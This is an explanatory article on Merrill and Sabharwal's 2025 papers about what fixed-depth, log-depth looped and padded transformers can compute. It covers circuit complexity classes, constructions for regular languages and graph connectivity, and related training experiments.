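# Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 results on transformer depth and padding tokens

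## What was known before 2025 about the limits of fixed-depth transformers

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have spent several years working out which problems transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, can solve with the right weights and which they cannot solve with any weights. In 2025, when Merrill was at New York University and Sabharwal at the Allen Institute for AI, they published *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* and *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* at the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

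Language models usually work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, and reading them back before they answer. This is slow because each token (a word or piece of a word) has to wait for the one before it. Merrill and Sabharwal asked what a model gains from more layers, or from a stretch of blank tokens, instead of written reasoning.

Their question is about *expressive power*, the set of problems that a model can solve with some setting of its weights. Training cannot produce a model that solves a problem outside this set, and it may fail to find the right weights even when they exist.

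### One pass through the layers

A transformer turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with *attention*. For every position $i$, the model scores the vectors at the other positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of those vectors to the vector at $i$. A small feedforward network then transforms each position's vector separately.

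The new vector at position $i$ depends only on vectors from the layer below, so the hardware can update all positions in a layer at once. This is a large part of why people can train transformers on so much text. It also means the layers are the only sequential steps in a forward pass, so a model with 32 layers performs 32 rounds of updates whether the input has fifty tokens or fifty thousand.

A fixed number of layers seems too few for some problems. Suppose there are five cups in a row and a long list of instructions, each of which rearranges them. The problem is to decide whether every cup ends up where it started. The obvious method takes one step per instruction. Merging neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, takes only about $\log n$ rounds for $n$ instructions, but that number still grows with the length of the list.

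Proofs about transformers often assume *averaging-hard attention*, a simplification of the softmax attention used in real models. Softmax gives every position some weight, however small. Averaging-hard attention splits the weight equally among the tokens with the highest score and ignores the rest, so scores of 1, 5, 5 and 2 become weights of 0, ½, ½ and 0. Softmax approaches this behavior as its temperature, the parameter that controls how evenly it spreads the weight, goes to zero. A real model can approximate averaging-hard attention for any one input length, but, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge in the padding paper, the approximation breaks down on longer inputs.

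### Circuits and complexity classes

Theorists make "too few rounds" precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of logic gates with no cycles. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is analogous to the number of layers in a transformer. Each circuit takes a fixed number of input bits, so solving a problem at every length requires a family of circuits, one for each input length $n$.

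A circuit family, which has a separate circuit for each input length, can solve problems that no algorithm can if nothing restricts how the circuits are chosen. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives the standard example, in which all computer programs are numbered and the $n$-th circuit outputs 1 on a string of $n$ ones exactly when program $n$ eventually halts. Each circuit only has to output a constant, yet the family solves the halting problem. *Uniformity* conditions rule this out by requiring a simple procedure that builds the $n$-th circuit from $n$. Under L-uniformity, for instance, the procedure may use only logarithmic memory.

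The classes below run from smallest to largest. Every circuit in them has polynomial size.

| Class | What solves its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC$^0$ | Circuits of fixed depth with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates | Are more than half of the bits 1? |
| NC$^1$ | Circuits of depth $O(\log n)$ whose gates take two inputs | Are the five cups back in place? |
| L | An algorithm with logarithmic memory | Does a path join two vertices of an undirected graph? |
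| NL | The same, with nondeterministic guesses | The same question when edges are one-way |
| TC$^d$, $d \ge 1$ | TC$^0$'s gates at depth $O(\log^d n)$ | For $d=1$: does a string belong to a given context-free language? |
| NC | All the TC$^d$ together | What is the product of a long list of matrices? |
| P | An algorithm that runs in polynomial time | What does a given circuit output on a given input? |

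In symbols,

$$\mathsf{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathsf{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathsf{L} \subseteq \mathsf{NL} \subseteq \mathsf{TC}^1 \subseteq \mathsf{TC}^2 \subseteq \cdots \subseteq \mathsf{NC} \subseteq \mathsf{P}.$$

NC is the class of problems that polynomially many processors can solve quickly in parallel. An example of an NL algorithm is a search for a target vertex in a graph with one-way edges. The algorithm stores only its current vertex and guesses which edge to follow next, and the answer is yes if some sequence of guesses reaches the target.

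The cup problem is a *regular language*, a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize in one pass. The machine needs 120 states, one for each order of the cups. NC$^1$ contains every regular language, and the cup problem is *complete* for NC$^1$, meaning that an easy translation turns any other problem in the class into a question about cups. Undirected connectivity is complete for L in the same sense, and directed connectivity for NL. If a TC$^0$ circuit family could solve one of these complete problems, every problem in its class would be in TC$^0$.

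### The 2023 upper bound

The main theorem of *The Parallelism Tradeoff* places transformers at the bottom of this chain. It covers any transformer with a fixed number of layers $d$ and $O(\log n)$-bit numbers, which are precise enough to represent a position in the input but not to encode the whole input in one vector. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that L-uniform families of TC$^0$ circuits can simulate all such transformers.

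The proof rests on a counting trick. A function of $c \log n$ bits has only $2^{c\log n} = n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit of polynomial size can hold its entire truth table. The circuit needs a row of NOT gates, one AND gate for each possible input and one OR gate for each output bit, which makes depth 3. This handles whatever the model computes from one or two vectors at a time, however complicated the formula. Only the sums in attention run over all $n$ positions, and those call for majority-type gates. Write $d_\oplus$ for the fixed depth of a circuit that adds $n$ numbers. Simulating one layer then takes

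- depth 3 for the scores of all pairs of positions, in parallel,
- depth $d_\oplus$ for the total that normalizes them,
- depth 3 to multiply each vector by its weight,
- depth $d_\oplus$ to add up the weighted vectors,
- depth 3 for the feedforward network.

Another 3 at the start turns tokens into vectors, so the whole circuit has depth

$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d .$$

This expression does not depend on $n$. The circuit is also uniform, because it is so repetitive that a machine can print it while storing little more than a few counters.

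The argument assumes both limited precision and a fixed number of layers, but the limit on precision matters less. In *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$*, Chiang (2025) proved the same upper bound for softmax transformers with polynomially many bits of precision, and under a stricter uniformity condition. If the number of layers $d$ grows like $\log n$, however, the same count gives a circuit of depth $O(\log n)$, and the upper bound rises to TC$^1$.

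The theorem rules out specific problems only if certain conjectures hold. If TC$^0$ differs from NC$^1$, no fixed-depth transformer solves the cup problem at every length, so such models cannot recognize every regular language, though they can recognize many easy ones, such as the set of strings that contain no 1. They cannot solve undirected connectivity if TC$^0$ differs from L, or directed connectivity if TC$^0$ differs from NL. The first assumption is the strongest. Because NC$^1$ lies inside L and L inside NL, separating TC$^0$ from NC$^1$ would also separate it from L and NL, whereas the limits on connectivity could still hold if TC$^0$ turned out to equal NC$^1$.

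Merrill and Sabharwal stress that the limits are also asymptotic. A fixed-depth transformer may solve all these problems on short inputs, and the theorem doesn't specify a length at which it must start to fail. The theorem also doesn't rule out a model that is right only most of the time. They still suggested, while acknowledging that this was speculative, that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will run into similar limits. This is the "parallelism tradeoff" of the title.

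The converse question was whether transformers can solve everything in TC$^0$. The 2023 paper partly answered it by showing that a transformer with $2d$ layers can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth $d$ if the input includes a description of the circuit. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covered all of TC$^0$, using models whose vectors grow polynomially with the input length. The question stayed open for vectors of fixed size, even with blank tokens added, until the second of the 2025 papers.

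### The conjectures in December 2026

Nobody has proved that any two classes in the chain differ. Any such proof would also show that TC$^0$ and P differ, and the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026) lists whether they are equal as an open question. The nearest known separation is one step lower, between AC$^0$ and TC$^0$. AC$^0$ circuits have fixed depth and no majority gates, and they provably cannot compute majority.

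AI systems then solved a long list of open problems in the autumn of 2026, including one about a class in the chain. In October, Fortnow (2026) reported in *Open No More* that OpenAI had released a full derandomization of logarithmic space, which means that coin flips do not let an algorithm with logarithmic memory solve any more problems. Within about a week, OpenAI added a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (Computational Complexity, *Complexity and Lean*, 2026). The result shows that the randomized versions of L are equal to L, but it does not separate L from any class above or below it.

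In November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof brings no technique for separating the traditional classes. He also calls it the most important complexity result of the year so far, which suggests that no one has separated TC$^0$ from P in the meantime. So the limits on fixed-depth transformers are as conditional as they were in 2023.

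### What chain of thought adds

Each time a model generates a token and reads it back, it makes another full pass through its layers. A chain of $t$ tokens therefore requires $t$ passes in sequence, so the fixed-depth bound no longer applies to the whole computation.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that a transformer can recognize any regular language by generating $n+1$ tokens on an input of length $n$. For each input symbol, the transformer generates a token representing the state that the language's finite-state machine reaches after reading that symbol. In the cup problem, this state is the current order of the cups. The transformer computes each state from the previous one, which is the token it just generated, and the next input symbol, which attention retrieves from $n$ positions back. The feedforward network stores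 the machine's transition table.

The fetching is harder than it sounds. Attention computes averages, so it supplies counts as fractions, and the denominators differ from position to position. The remedy is the *layer-norm hash*,

$$\phi(x,y) = \mathrm{layer\_norm}(x,\,y,\,-x,\,-y),$$

where layer norm rescales the vector to length one. The rescaling cancels a common denominator, so that $\phi(x/i,\,1/i) = \phi(x,1)$, and the inner product of $\phi(q,1)$ and $\phi(k,1)$ equals 1 exactly when $q = k$. Attention can then pick out the position whose number matches. Both 2025 papers use the same device.

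With more tokens, the method extends to Turing machines, the standard model of a general computer with a memory tape. Each generated token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction the read-write head moved in one step. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer uses the past moves to locate the head, then retrieves the token that recorded the latest write there. A computation of $t(n)$ steps takes $t(n)$ tokens, plus those for the output. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that generates $t(n)$ tokens in about $n^2 + t(n)^2$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. Transformers with polynomially many chain-of-thought tokens can therefore solve exactly the problems in P. Directed connectivity needs at most on the order of $n^2$ tokens.

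The constructions assume averaging-hard attention and a slightly generalized layer norm. The one for Turing machines also requires each position to attend only to earlier positions, not to itself. Li and colleagues instead used constant precision and simulated circuits by generating about one token per gate. Without a chain of thought, constant-precision transformers stay inside AC$^0$, so the proof that polynomially many generated tokens add power doesn't depend on a conjecture.

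The price is time. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves thought a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably intractable in practice.

### Padding and looping

The two alternatives in the 2025 papers keep most of the work parallel. *Padding tokens* are blank tokens that the user appends to the input, for instance $n^2$ of them. Their content is fixed in advance, so the model can process them all at once. They carry no information, but each gives the model one more vector per layer for storing intermediate results. Padding alone cannot take a fixed-depth transformer beyond TC$^0$, because a polynomially longer input still gives a circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size.

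*Looping* changes the depth. In the definition that Merrill and Sabharwal use in the log-depth paper, a model has $s$ initial layers, a block of $r$ layers that it runs $d(n)$ times, and $t$ final layers, for a total of

$$s + r\,d(n) + t .$$

A looped transformer's depth grows with the input while its number of parameters stays the same. It must use one set of weights for every input length, which serves the same purpose as uniformity in circuits. If designers could choose new weights for each length, they could encode answers in them, as in the circuits for the halting problem.

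## March 2025: letting depth grow with the logarithm of input length

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal run a looped transformer's repeated block about $\log_2 n$ times on an input of length $n$, or about 20 times for a million tokens. They prove that this is enough to recognize any regular language and, with padding tokens, to solve graph connectivity. If the usual conjectures hold, a fixed-depth transformer can do neither.

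### Regular languages: composing maps in pairs

Theorem 1 extends the pairwise merging of cup instructions to every finite-state machine. Each symbol acts as a map that gives the next state for every possible current state. Two neighbouring maps compose into one map that covers both symbols. A machine with $k$ states has at most $k^k$ maps, however long the input, so a feedforward network of fixed size can store the table of all their compositions.

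Take a counter with states 0, 1 and 2. The symbol *a* adds one, going from 2 back to 0, and the symbol *b* resets the counter to 0. If a map is a list of where 0, 1 and 2 lead, then *a* is [1, 2, 0] and *b* is [0, 0, 0]. The string *aabaaaaa* takes three rounds:

| Round | Maps after the round |
|---|---|
| 1 | *aa* = [2, 0, 1], *ba* = [1, 1, 1], *aa* = [2, 0, 1], *aa* = [2, 0, 1] |
| 2 | *aaba* = [1, 1, 1], *aaaa* = [1, 2, 0] |
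| 3 | *aabaaaaa* = [2, 2, 2] |

Every starting state leads to 2, which is also where a reader who starts at 0 and goes symbol by symbol ends up.

In the transformer, the map for each stretch of the string is stored in the vector of the last token in that stretch. All eight tokens start active. In each round, an active token attends to the nearest active token on its left, retrieves that token's map, and replaces its own map with the composition of the two. Every second active token then drops out, which leaves tokens 2, 4, 6 and 8 after the first round, 4 and 8 after the second, and only 8 after the third.

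If the length is not a power of two, some stretches have no partner. With six symbols, the map for the last two is left over after the first round. An end marker after the string takes this map and later composes it with the map for the first four symbols. The repeated block has eight layers. After the loop, eight more layers run one extra round, and a ninth checks whether the finished map sends the starting state to an accepting state.

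### Dividing small integers

Most of the proof deals with how to decide which tokens stay active. A looped block has the same weights in every round, so it has to compute their positions. If every layer had its own weights, the designer could write each round's positions into that round's layers. To compute the positions in the looped block, each token counts the active tokens up to and including itself, and stays active if the count is even.

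Lemma 1 provides the test for evenness, and more. It gives a seven-layer transformer that can divide a number $a_i$ by $m$ at each position $i$, as long as $a_i \le i$, and store both the quotient and the remainder. For $m = 4$, the layers do the following:

1. Each position $i$ searches for position $i/4$. The search succeeds only at multiples of 4, so position 8 stores the quotient 2.
2. Every position copies the quotient from the nearest multiple of 4 at or before it. Position 11 gets 2 from position 8.
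3. Each position computes the numbers of the two positions before it.
4. It checks whether those two positions have the same quotient as itself.
5. Position 11 averages over the positions that share its quotient, leaving out the first. These are 9, 10 and 11. Position 9 contributes 1 and the others 0, so the average is 1/3, and the layer-norm hash turns 1/3 into the remainder, 3.
6. A position that needs to divide $a_i$ retrieves the answers from position $a_i$. This is why $a_i$ must not exceed $i$.
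7. The last layer erases the intermediate values.

The erasing matters because a transformer layer adds its output to the vector already in place, through a *residual connection*. In a loop, values left over from one round would corrupt the next. The construction therefore recomputes each value it no longer needs and subtracts it.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) had already given a log-depth construction for regular languages. In it, Liu, Ash, Goel and colleagues composed maps in much the same way, but with different weights for each input length, no residual connections and special positional encodings. Merrill and Sabharwal use one set of weights for all lengths, keep the residual connections, and need a positional encoding only to tell the first token from the rest. They do assume a learned mask that selects which parts of a vector each layer reads. According to *The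 Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the theoretical advance is mainly the looping. It also notes that Liu and colleagues converted their construction to softmax attention, with weights that grow with the length of the longest input.

Many regular languages don't need the extra depth. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that, if TC$^0$ differs from NC$^1$, fixed-depth transformers with averaging-hard attention can track state for exactly the *soluble* problems. A problem is soluble if its machine decomposes into resets and counters modulo a prime. The three-state counter is soluble, so a fixed number of layers would be enough. Tracking the five cups is not soluble, and neither is tracking the variables of a program that keeps swapping their values.

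The pairwise method also works beyond regular languages, for any associative operation that a fixed number of layers can perform on two values. Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether log depth suffices for context-free languages and for evaluating Boolean formulas. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) showed that log depth is enough for every context-free language if the input has many padding tokens, and for Boolean formulas even without padding.

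### Graph connectivity: doubling the length of paths

Theorem 2 applies the same doubling to paths. For a graph with $n$ vertices, the transformer computes two families of true-or-false values. $B_\ell(i,j)$ is true if a path of length at most $2^\ell$ leads from $i$ to $j$. $C_{\ell+1}(i,k,j)$ is true if two such paths meet at $k$, one from $i$ to $k$ and one from $k$ to $j$. At the start, $B_0(i,j)$ is true if $i = j$ or an edge leads from $i$ to $j$. Each round then computes

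$$C_{\ell+1}(i,k,j) = B_\ell(i,k) \wedge B_\ell(k,j), \qquad B_{\ell+1}(i,j) = \exists k\; C_{\ell+1}(i,k,j).$$

On the path 1–2–3–4–5, the model finds that 1 connects to 5 in two rounds. $B_0$ is true for neighbours such as (1, 2) and (2, 3). In the first round, $C_1(1,2,3)$ and $C_1(3,4,5)$ are true, so $B_1(1,3)$ and $B_1(3,5)$ are also true. In the second round, these two paths meet at 3, so $C_2(1,3,5)$ is true and therefore $B_2(1,5)$ is too. The model still runs a third round because $\lceil \log_2 5 \rceil = 3$, but this does not change any values.

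The input begins with the graph's adjacency matrix, which has one token for each of the $n^2$ pairs of vertices. The matrix is followed by $n^3$ padding tokens, one for each triple $(i,k,j)$, and then the two vertices in question, written in unary. The five-vertex path needs 25 matrix tokens, 125 padding tokens and six tokens for vertices 1 and 5. The first 17 layers prepare the computation, mostly by using Lemma 1 to turn each token's position into its pair or triple of vertices.

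The loop has two layers. In the first, the padding token for $(i,k,j)$ retrieves $B_\ell(i,k)$ and $B_\ell(k,j)$ from the matrix tokens and combines them. In the second, the matrix token for $(i,j)$ averages the results over all $n$ midpoints. The average is zero if no midpoint works and at least $1/n$ if one does, so comparing it with $1/(2n)$ shows whether any midpoint works. The matrix tokens come before the padding tokens they read, so some attention heads must attend to later tokens, which the heads of ordinary language models cannot do.

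Attention can check all $n$ midpoints in one layer. A circuit of two-input gates would need about $\log n$ levels for that step alone. Directed connectivity is complete for NL, so no log-depth circuit of such gates can solve it unless NC$^1$ = NL. The later padding paper builds on this construction to cover all of NL.

### What the theorems imply for 32 and 80 layers

Real models have a fixed number of layers and a limit on input length. Merrill and Sabharwal focused on this case in a 2024 workshop version of the paper, which asked what a transformer can compute on inputs of bounded length. One can answer this question with the constructions by fixing the number of layers and solving for the input length $n$.

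For regular languages, the version with the fewest layers does not loop them. When each layer has its own weights, a single layer can compute which tokens are active, which reduces the total from $8\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 9$ layers to $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$. The paper gives two sets of limits on input length based on the second formula. According to the introduction, 32 layers are enough for strings of 107 symbols and 80 layers for 440,000. Corollary 1.2 gives about 55 and 220,000 for the same depths.

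The difference comes from rounding. Without rounding up, $4\log_2 n + 5 \le 32$ gives $n \le 2^{6.75} \approx 107$. The corollary replaces $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ with the larger quantity $\log_2 n + 1$, which gives $2^{5.75} \approx 54$, and adds one for the end marker. But the number of rounds is a whole number. Six rounds take 29 layers and seven take 33, so the construction handles 64 symbols with 32 layers. With 80 layers, it can run 18 rounds and handle $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ symbols.

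| Construction | Layers needed | Limit at 32 layers | Limit at 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular language, separate weights | $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ | 64 symbols | 262,144 symbols |
| Regular language, looped | $8\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 9$ | 4 symbols | 256 symbols |
| Graph connectivity, looped | $2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 18$ | 128 vertices | 2.1 billion vertices |

With 80 layers, the looped construction handles only 256 symbols. These numbers are guaranteed minimums, and other weights might handle longer inputs at the same depth.

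Merrill and Sabharwal call the limits at 80 layers "practically unbounded". For graphs, this is true only if padding is ignored. A graph with 128 vertices needs $128^3 = 2{,}097{,}152$ padding tokens, and one with 2.1 billion vertices would need about $10^{28}$. A context window of one million tokens fits at most 99 vertices, which 32 layers can handle, so an 80-layer model with the same window would gain nothing from its other 48 layers. Theorem 2 doesn't show that this much padding is necessary, but the practical claim depends on finding a construction that uses less.

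### Why width is a poor substitute

Making the vectors wider as inputs get longer, while keeping the depth fixed, does not help much. Theorem 3 shows that if the width grows only polynomially with $n$, a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC$^0$, just as it does with polynomial padding. The proof extends the 2023 circuit simulation. A machine with logarithmic memory computes the weights for each input length, and the circuit includes them as constants.

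If TC$^0$ differs from NC$^1$, a fixed-depth model needs width that grows faster than any polynomial to solve the cup problem at every length, whereas a fixed-width model needs only logarithmic depth. A companion theorem puts a similar limit on short chains of thought. None of these theorems shows that depth must grow as fast as $\log n$.

### The experiment on permutations

To see what transformers learn in training, Merrill and Sabharwal used a version of the cup problem with the group A$_5$, the 60 even permutations of five objects. The input is a sequence of these permutations, and at every position the model must output the product of all the permutations so far. This task requires more than Theorem 1 guarantees, since the theorem's construction gives an answer only at the end of the string.

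They trained ordinary transformers, without looping, on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. One series had width 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and widths of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. Training directly on long sequences failed, so they started with sequences of length 2 and kept doubling the length. For each combination of depth and width they kept the best run, and recorded the last position $n$ at which the model was at least 95% accurate. The fitted curves were

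$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8 \quad (r^2 = 0.93), \qquad n = 7.2\log_2 w - 41.7 \quad (r^2 = 0.98),$$

where $d$ is depth, $w$ is width and $r^2$ measures how well the line fits, with 1 as a perfect fit.

On both curves, the model with 6 layers and width 512 can track permutations over about 23 tokens. Increasing the depth to 24 layers raises this to about 313 tokens. Doubling the width to 1,024 instead raises it to about 30. These two larger models are about the same size, because the number of parameters in a layer grows roughly with the square of the width, but the deeper one tracks permutations over about ten times as many tokens.

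Each doubling of the length requires 4.8 more layers. Merrill and Sabharwal compare this with the 4 layers per doubling in their construction with separate weights and the 8 in the looped one, and conclude that the trained models learned something comparable. The slopes are close, but the totals are far apart. With 24 layers, the construction with separate weights handles 16 symbols, while the trained model handles 313. At these lengths the trained models must be using their layers more efficiently than the construction does, perhaps by merging more than two permutations at a time. The similar slope is therefore weak evidence that they learned the algorithm in the proof.

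The evidence on width is weaker than the evidence on depth. Merrill and Sabharwal say that width must grow exponentially with length, but Theorem 3 gives only "faster than any polynomial", and the fitted line uses only four widths, which reach between about 9 and 30 tokens. The depth series has seven points, but they were not all obtained in the same way. Some depths had three runs and others up to eight, which matters when only the best run counts. The first five runs at depth 24 used sequences of at most 128 tokens and reached that limit.

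All of this comes from one task, and other experiments suggest that the depth a model needs in training depends on more than the difficulty of the problem. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on sequences of length 100 from many groups. As the theory suggests, S$_5$, the group of all permutations of five objects, needed the most layers. But A$_4$, a soluble subgroup of A$_5$, needed more layers than A$_5$. Liu and colleagues suspect that A$_5$ is easier to learn because its labels carry more information. In the direct training experiments of *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, transformers failed to learn the hardest kind of state tracking even at the lengths they had trained on. The success on A$_5$ may therefore be partly due to the gradual increase in length.

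The A$_5$ experiment also did not test the looped model of Theorem 1. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports a small test on S$_5$ in which a looped transformer that ran its block once per symbol got 68.2% of strings of length 40 entirely right, but none of length 1,000. With one pass for every eight symbols, it got at most 14.4% right at length 40, although the training data included strings that long. Getting a whole string right is a stricter standard than 95% accuracy at one position, but even with more passes than Theorem 1 requires, training did not produce weights that work at every length.

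## May to November 2025: adding padding tokens, alone and with looping

The connectivity construction used padding tokens as scratch space for one problem. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, which Merrill and Sabharwal posted in May 2025 and revised for NeurIPS in November, determines exactly which problems a transformer can solve with polynomially many padding tokens, first at fixed depth and then with looping.

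### Filler tokens before 2025

The question grew out of an experiment in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, where Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of digit strings, and the model must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7+2+1 and 5+2+3 both end in 0. A list of $n$ strings has on the order of $n^3$ triples, while a layer of attention compares only pairs. The researchers placed about $n^2$ dots between the list and the answer. In principle, each dot can add up one pair of strings, and the next layer can look for a third string that completes the sum.

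With the dots, a 4-layer model with 34 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on lists of 12 strings. Without them it reached 66%, which is close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data. On a second task, involving pairs of disguised numbers, accuracy was 93.6% with the dots and 78.7% without.

The model learned to use the dots only from a particular kind of training data, in which half of the examples had a written chain of thought in place of the dots. Each chain listed the pair sums in a fixed order, so no step depended on an earlier one. When Pfau and colleagues trained the model on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed near 71%. Chains of thought whose later steps depended on earlier results did not help either, although people usually reason that way.

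Results on ordinary language tasks were also mixed. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, scattered a learnable "pause" token through the pretraining text of a model with one billion parameters, then appended 10 or 50 copies to each question during finetuning and testing. This model beat a standard one on eight of nine tasks. It scored 18 points higher on the reading-comprehension test SQuAD, but its accuracy on grade-school math problems was only 8.5%, compared with 7.5% for the standard model. When pause tokens were first introduced during finetuning, the gains were fewer and smaller, and some scores fell.

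At that point, researchers had proved only an upper limit: a fixed-depth transformer with polynomial padding stays inside TC$^0$. Pfau and colleagues argued that dots should still help within TC$^0$, on problems whose logical statement nests many quantifiers ("there is an $i$ such that there is a $j$ such that ..."), because $n^k$ dots are enough to list every choice of $k$ positions. But the transformer would have to compute, from each dot's place in the row, which $k$ positions that dot stands for. This requires division with remainder, and Pfau and colleagues did not know whether a transformer with standard positional encodings could do it at every length. It also remained open whether padding lets a fixed-depth transformer solve every problem in TC$^0$.

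### One padding token for each assignment

Lemma 1 of the log-depth paper provides the missing division, which lets Merrill and Sabharwal use the padding as a truth table. A logical formula with $k$ variables, each ranging over the $n$ input positions, has $n^k$ possible assignments, and each padding token evaluates the formula for one of them.

Take the string *aab* and the formula

$$\varphi(i,j) = (i < j) \wedge a(i) \wedge b(j),$$

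which is true if position $i$ comes before position $j$, $i$ holds an *a*, and $j$ holds a *b*. Two variables over three positions require nine padding tokens. If their numbers run from 0 to 8, token 5 divides 5 by 3, gets quotient 1 and remainder 2, and so represents $i = 2$, $j = 3$. It then retrieves the symbols at those two positions, and its feedforward network combines the three conditions. The nine tokens end up with these values:

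| | $j=1$ | $j=2$ | $j=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i=1$ | false | false | true |
| $i=2$ | false | false | true |
| $i=3$ | false | false | false |

Attention evaluates quantifiers by averaging. For "some pair satisfies $\varphi$", it averages over all nine tokens and gets 2/9, and the feedforward network checks that this is above zero. For "most pairs satisfy $\varphi$", the feedforward network compares the same 2/9 with 1/2, and the statement is false. For a quantifier over $i$ alone, attention averages only over tokens with the same $j$, so every token with $j=3$ gets 2/3. Each step of the formula takes a fixed number of layers. The formula stays the same for longer inputs, so they need more padding tokens but no more layers.

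Merrill and Sabharwal still had to find a logic that covers all of TC$^0$ and that a transformer can evaluate. The standard choice has a majority quantifier over single positions and a predicate that tests whether the $j$-th bit of a position $i$ is 1. There was no evident way to make a transformer compute that predicate. They avoided it by using a theorem that Barrington, Immerman and Straubing had proved in 1990, which shows that the logic covers the same problems without the bit predicate if majority ranges over pairs of positions, as in the example. Exactly $i \times j$ pairs $(x,y)$ have $x \le i$ and $y \le j$, so counting pairs amounts to multiplication, and a formula that can add and multiply can define binary digits. Averaging over pairs is no harder for a transformer than averaging over single positions, because every pair already has its own token.

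This logic describes *FO-uniform* TC$^0$, where a first-order (FO) formula using only order, addition and multiplication on gate numbers determines which gates have a wire between them. Chiang's upper bound already held under this condition, so the two bounds match, and fixed-depth transformers with polynomial padding solve exactly the problems in FO-uniform TC$^0$.

### Reductions, complete problems and looping

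For greater depths, Merrill and Sabharwal used *reductions*, the main tool of classical complexity theory. A reduction translates inputs to one problem into inputs to another while preserving the answer, and every problem in a class reduces to the class's complete problems. To show that transformers can solve every problem in a class, they therefore needed only to build one transformer that solves a complete problem and show that transformers can carry out the translations.

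Padding makes room for the translated input. A transformer computes a reduction if it can determine the symbol at any given position in the translation. Since the translation is only polynomially long, the model can set aside a group of padding tokens for each position and compute all the symbols in parallel. Later layers then treat these symbols as their input.

Directed connectivity shows how this works. A nondeterministic algorithm whose memory holds $c \log_2 n$ bits, including its place in the input, can be in only $n^c$ different situations. These situations are the vertices of a graph, with an edge wherever one step of the algorithm leads from one to another. The algorithm can answer yes exactly when a path leads from its starting situation to an accepting one. A first-order formula can express the local check of whether two situations are one step apart, so a fixed-depth padded transformer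 can build the graph. The path-doubling loop of the March paper then searches it in about $c \log_2 n$ rounds. Padded transformers with $O(\log n)$ looping can therefore solve every problem in NL. The loop uses one padding token for every triple of vertices, or $n^{3c}$ tokens in total.

Because L is contained in NL, the same models can carry out any translation that needs only logarithmic memory. This is enough to reach TC$^d$ through *circuit evaluation*, the problem of computing a circuit's output from a description of the circuit and its input bits. Circuit evaluation is complete for TC$^d$ when the circuits have depth $O(\log^d n)$. The translation places a description of the $n$-th circuit next to the input. The circuits are L-uniform, so writing that description takes only logarithmic memory.

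In each round of the loop, every gate whose inputs already have values computes its own value. A majority gate uses attention to average its inputs and checks whether the result exceeds 1/2. After about $\log^d n$ rounds, the output gate has a value. Conversely, the circuit simulation from 2023 shows that transformers with $\log^d n$ rounds are in TC$^d$, so the two classes are the same for every $d \ge 1$.

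Taken over all $d$, this gives NC. For an input of 1,000 tokens, $\log^2 n$ rounds is about 100. Evaluating circuits of unlimited depth is P-complete, so no fixed power of $\log n$ rounds is enough unless NC = P. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that NC is the best one could expect without giving up parallelism.

The May version stated the result for L-uniform TC$^d$, and the November version states it for FO-uniform TC$^d$. FO-uniformity is the stricter condition, but the two classes are equal for $d \geq 1$, which Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) call "uniformity collapse" in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*. FO-uniform circuits of logarithmic depth can carry out any logarithmic-memory computation, including the one that builds an L-uniform circuit. A simply wired circuit can therefore compute the description of a more complicated one and then evaluate it. This argument fails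 at fixed depth because TC$^0$ circuits may be too weak to compute the description, so L-uniform TC$^0$ may be larger than FO-uniform TC$^0$.

### Does padding add anything?

Knowing exactly which problems padded transformers can solve does not prove that they can do more than unpadded ones. Proving that requires finding a problem in TC$^0$ that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve without padding.

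London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved such a gap for models with constant precision, which use the same number of bits per number at every input length. The width of the models' vectors grows like $\log n$. With polynomial padding, these models solve exactly the problems in AC$^0$, the class without majority gates. Without padding, circuits of size $n^K$, with the same $K$ for every model, can simulate them, and AC$^0$ contains problems that need larger circuits.

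The proof applies to models whose weights can vary freely with input length. For uniform models, London and Kanade proved a weaker result. It compares models with the same fixed number of layers and allows a quasi-polynomial number of pause tokens, $2^{(\log n)^c}$, which grows faster than any polynomial.

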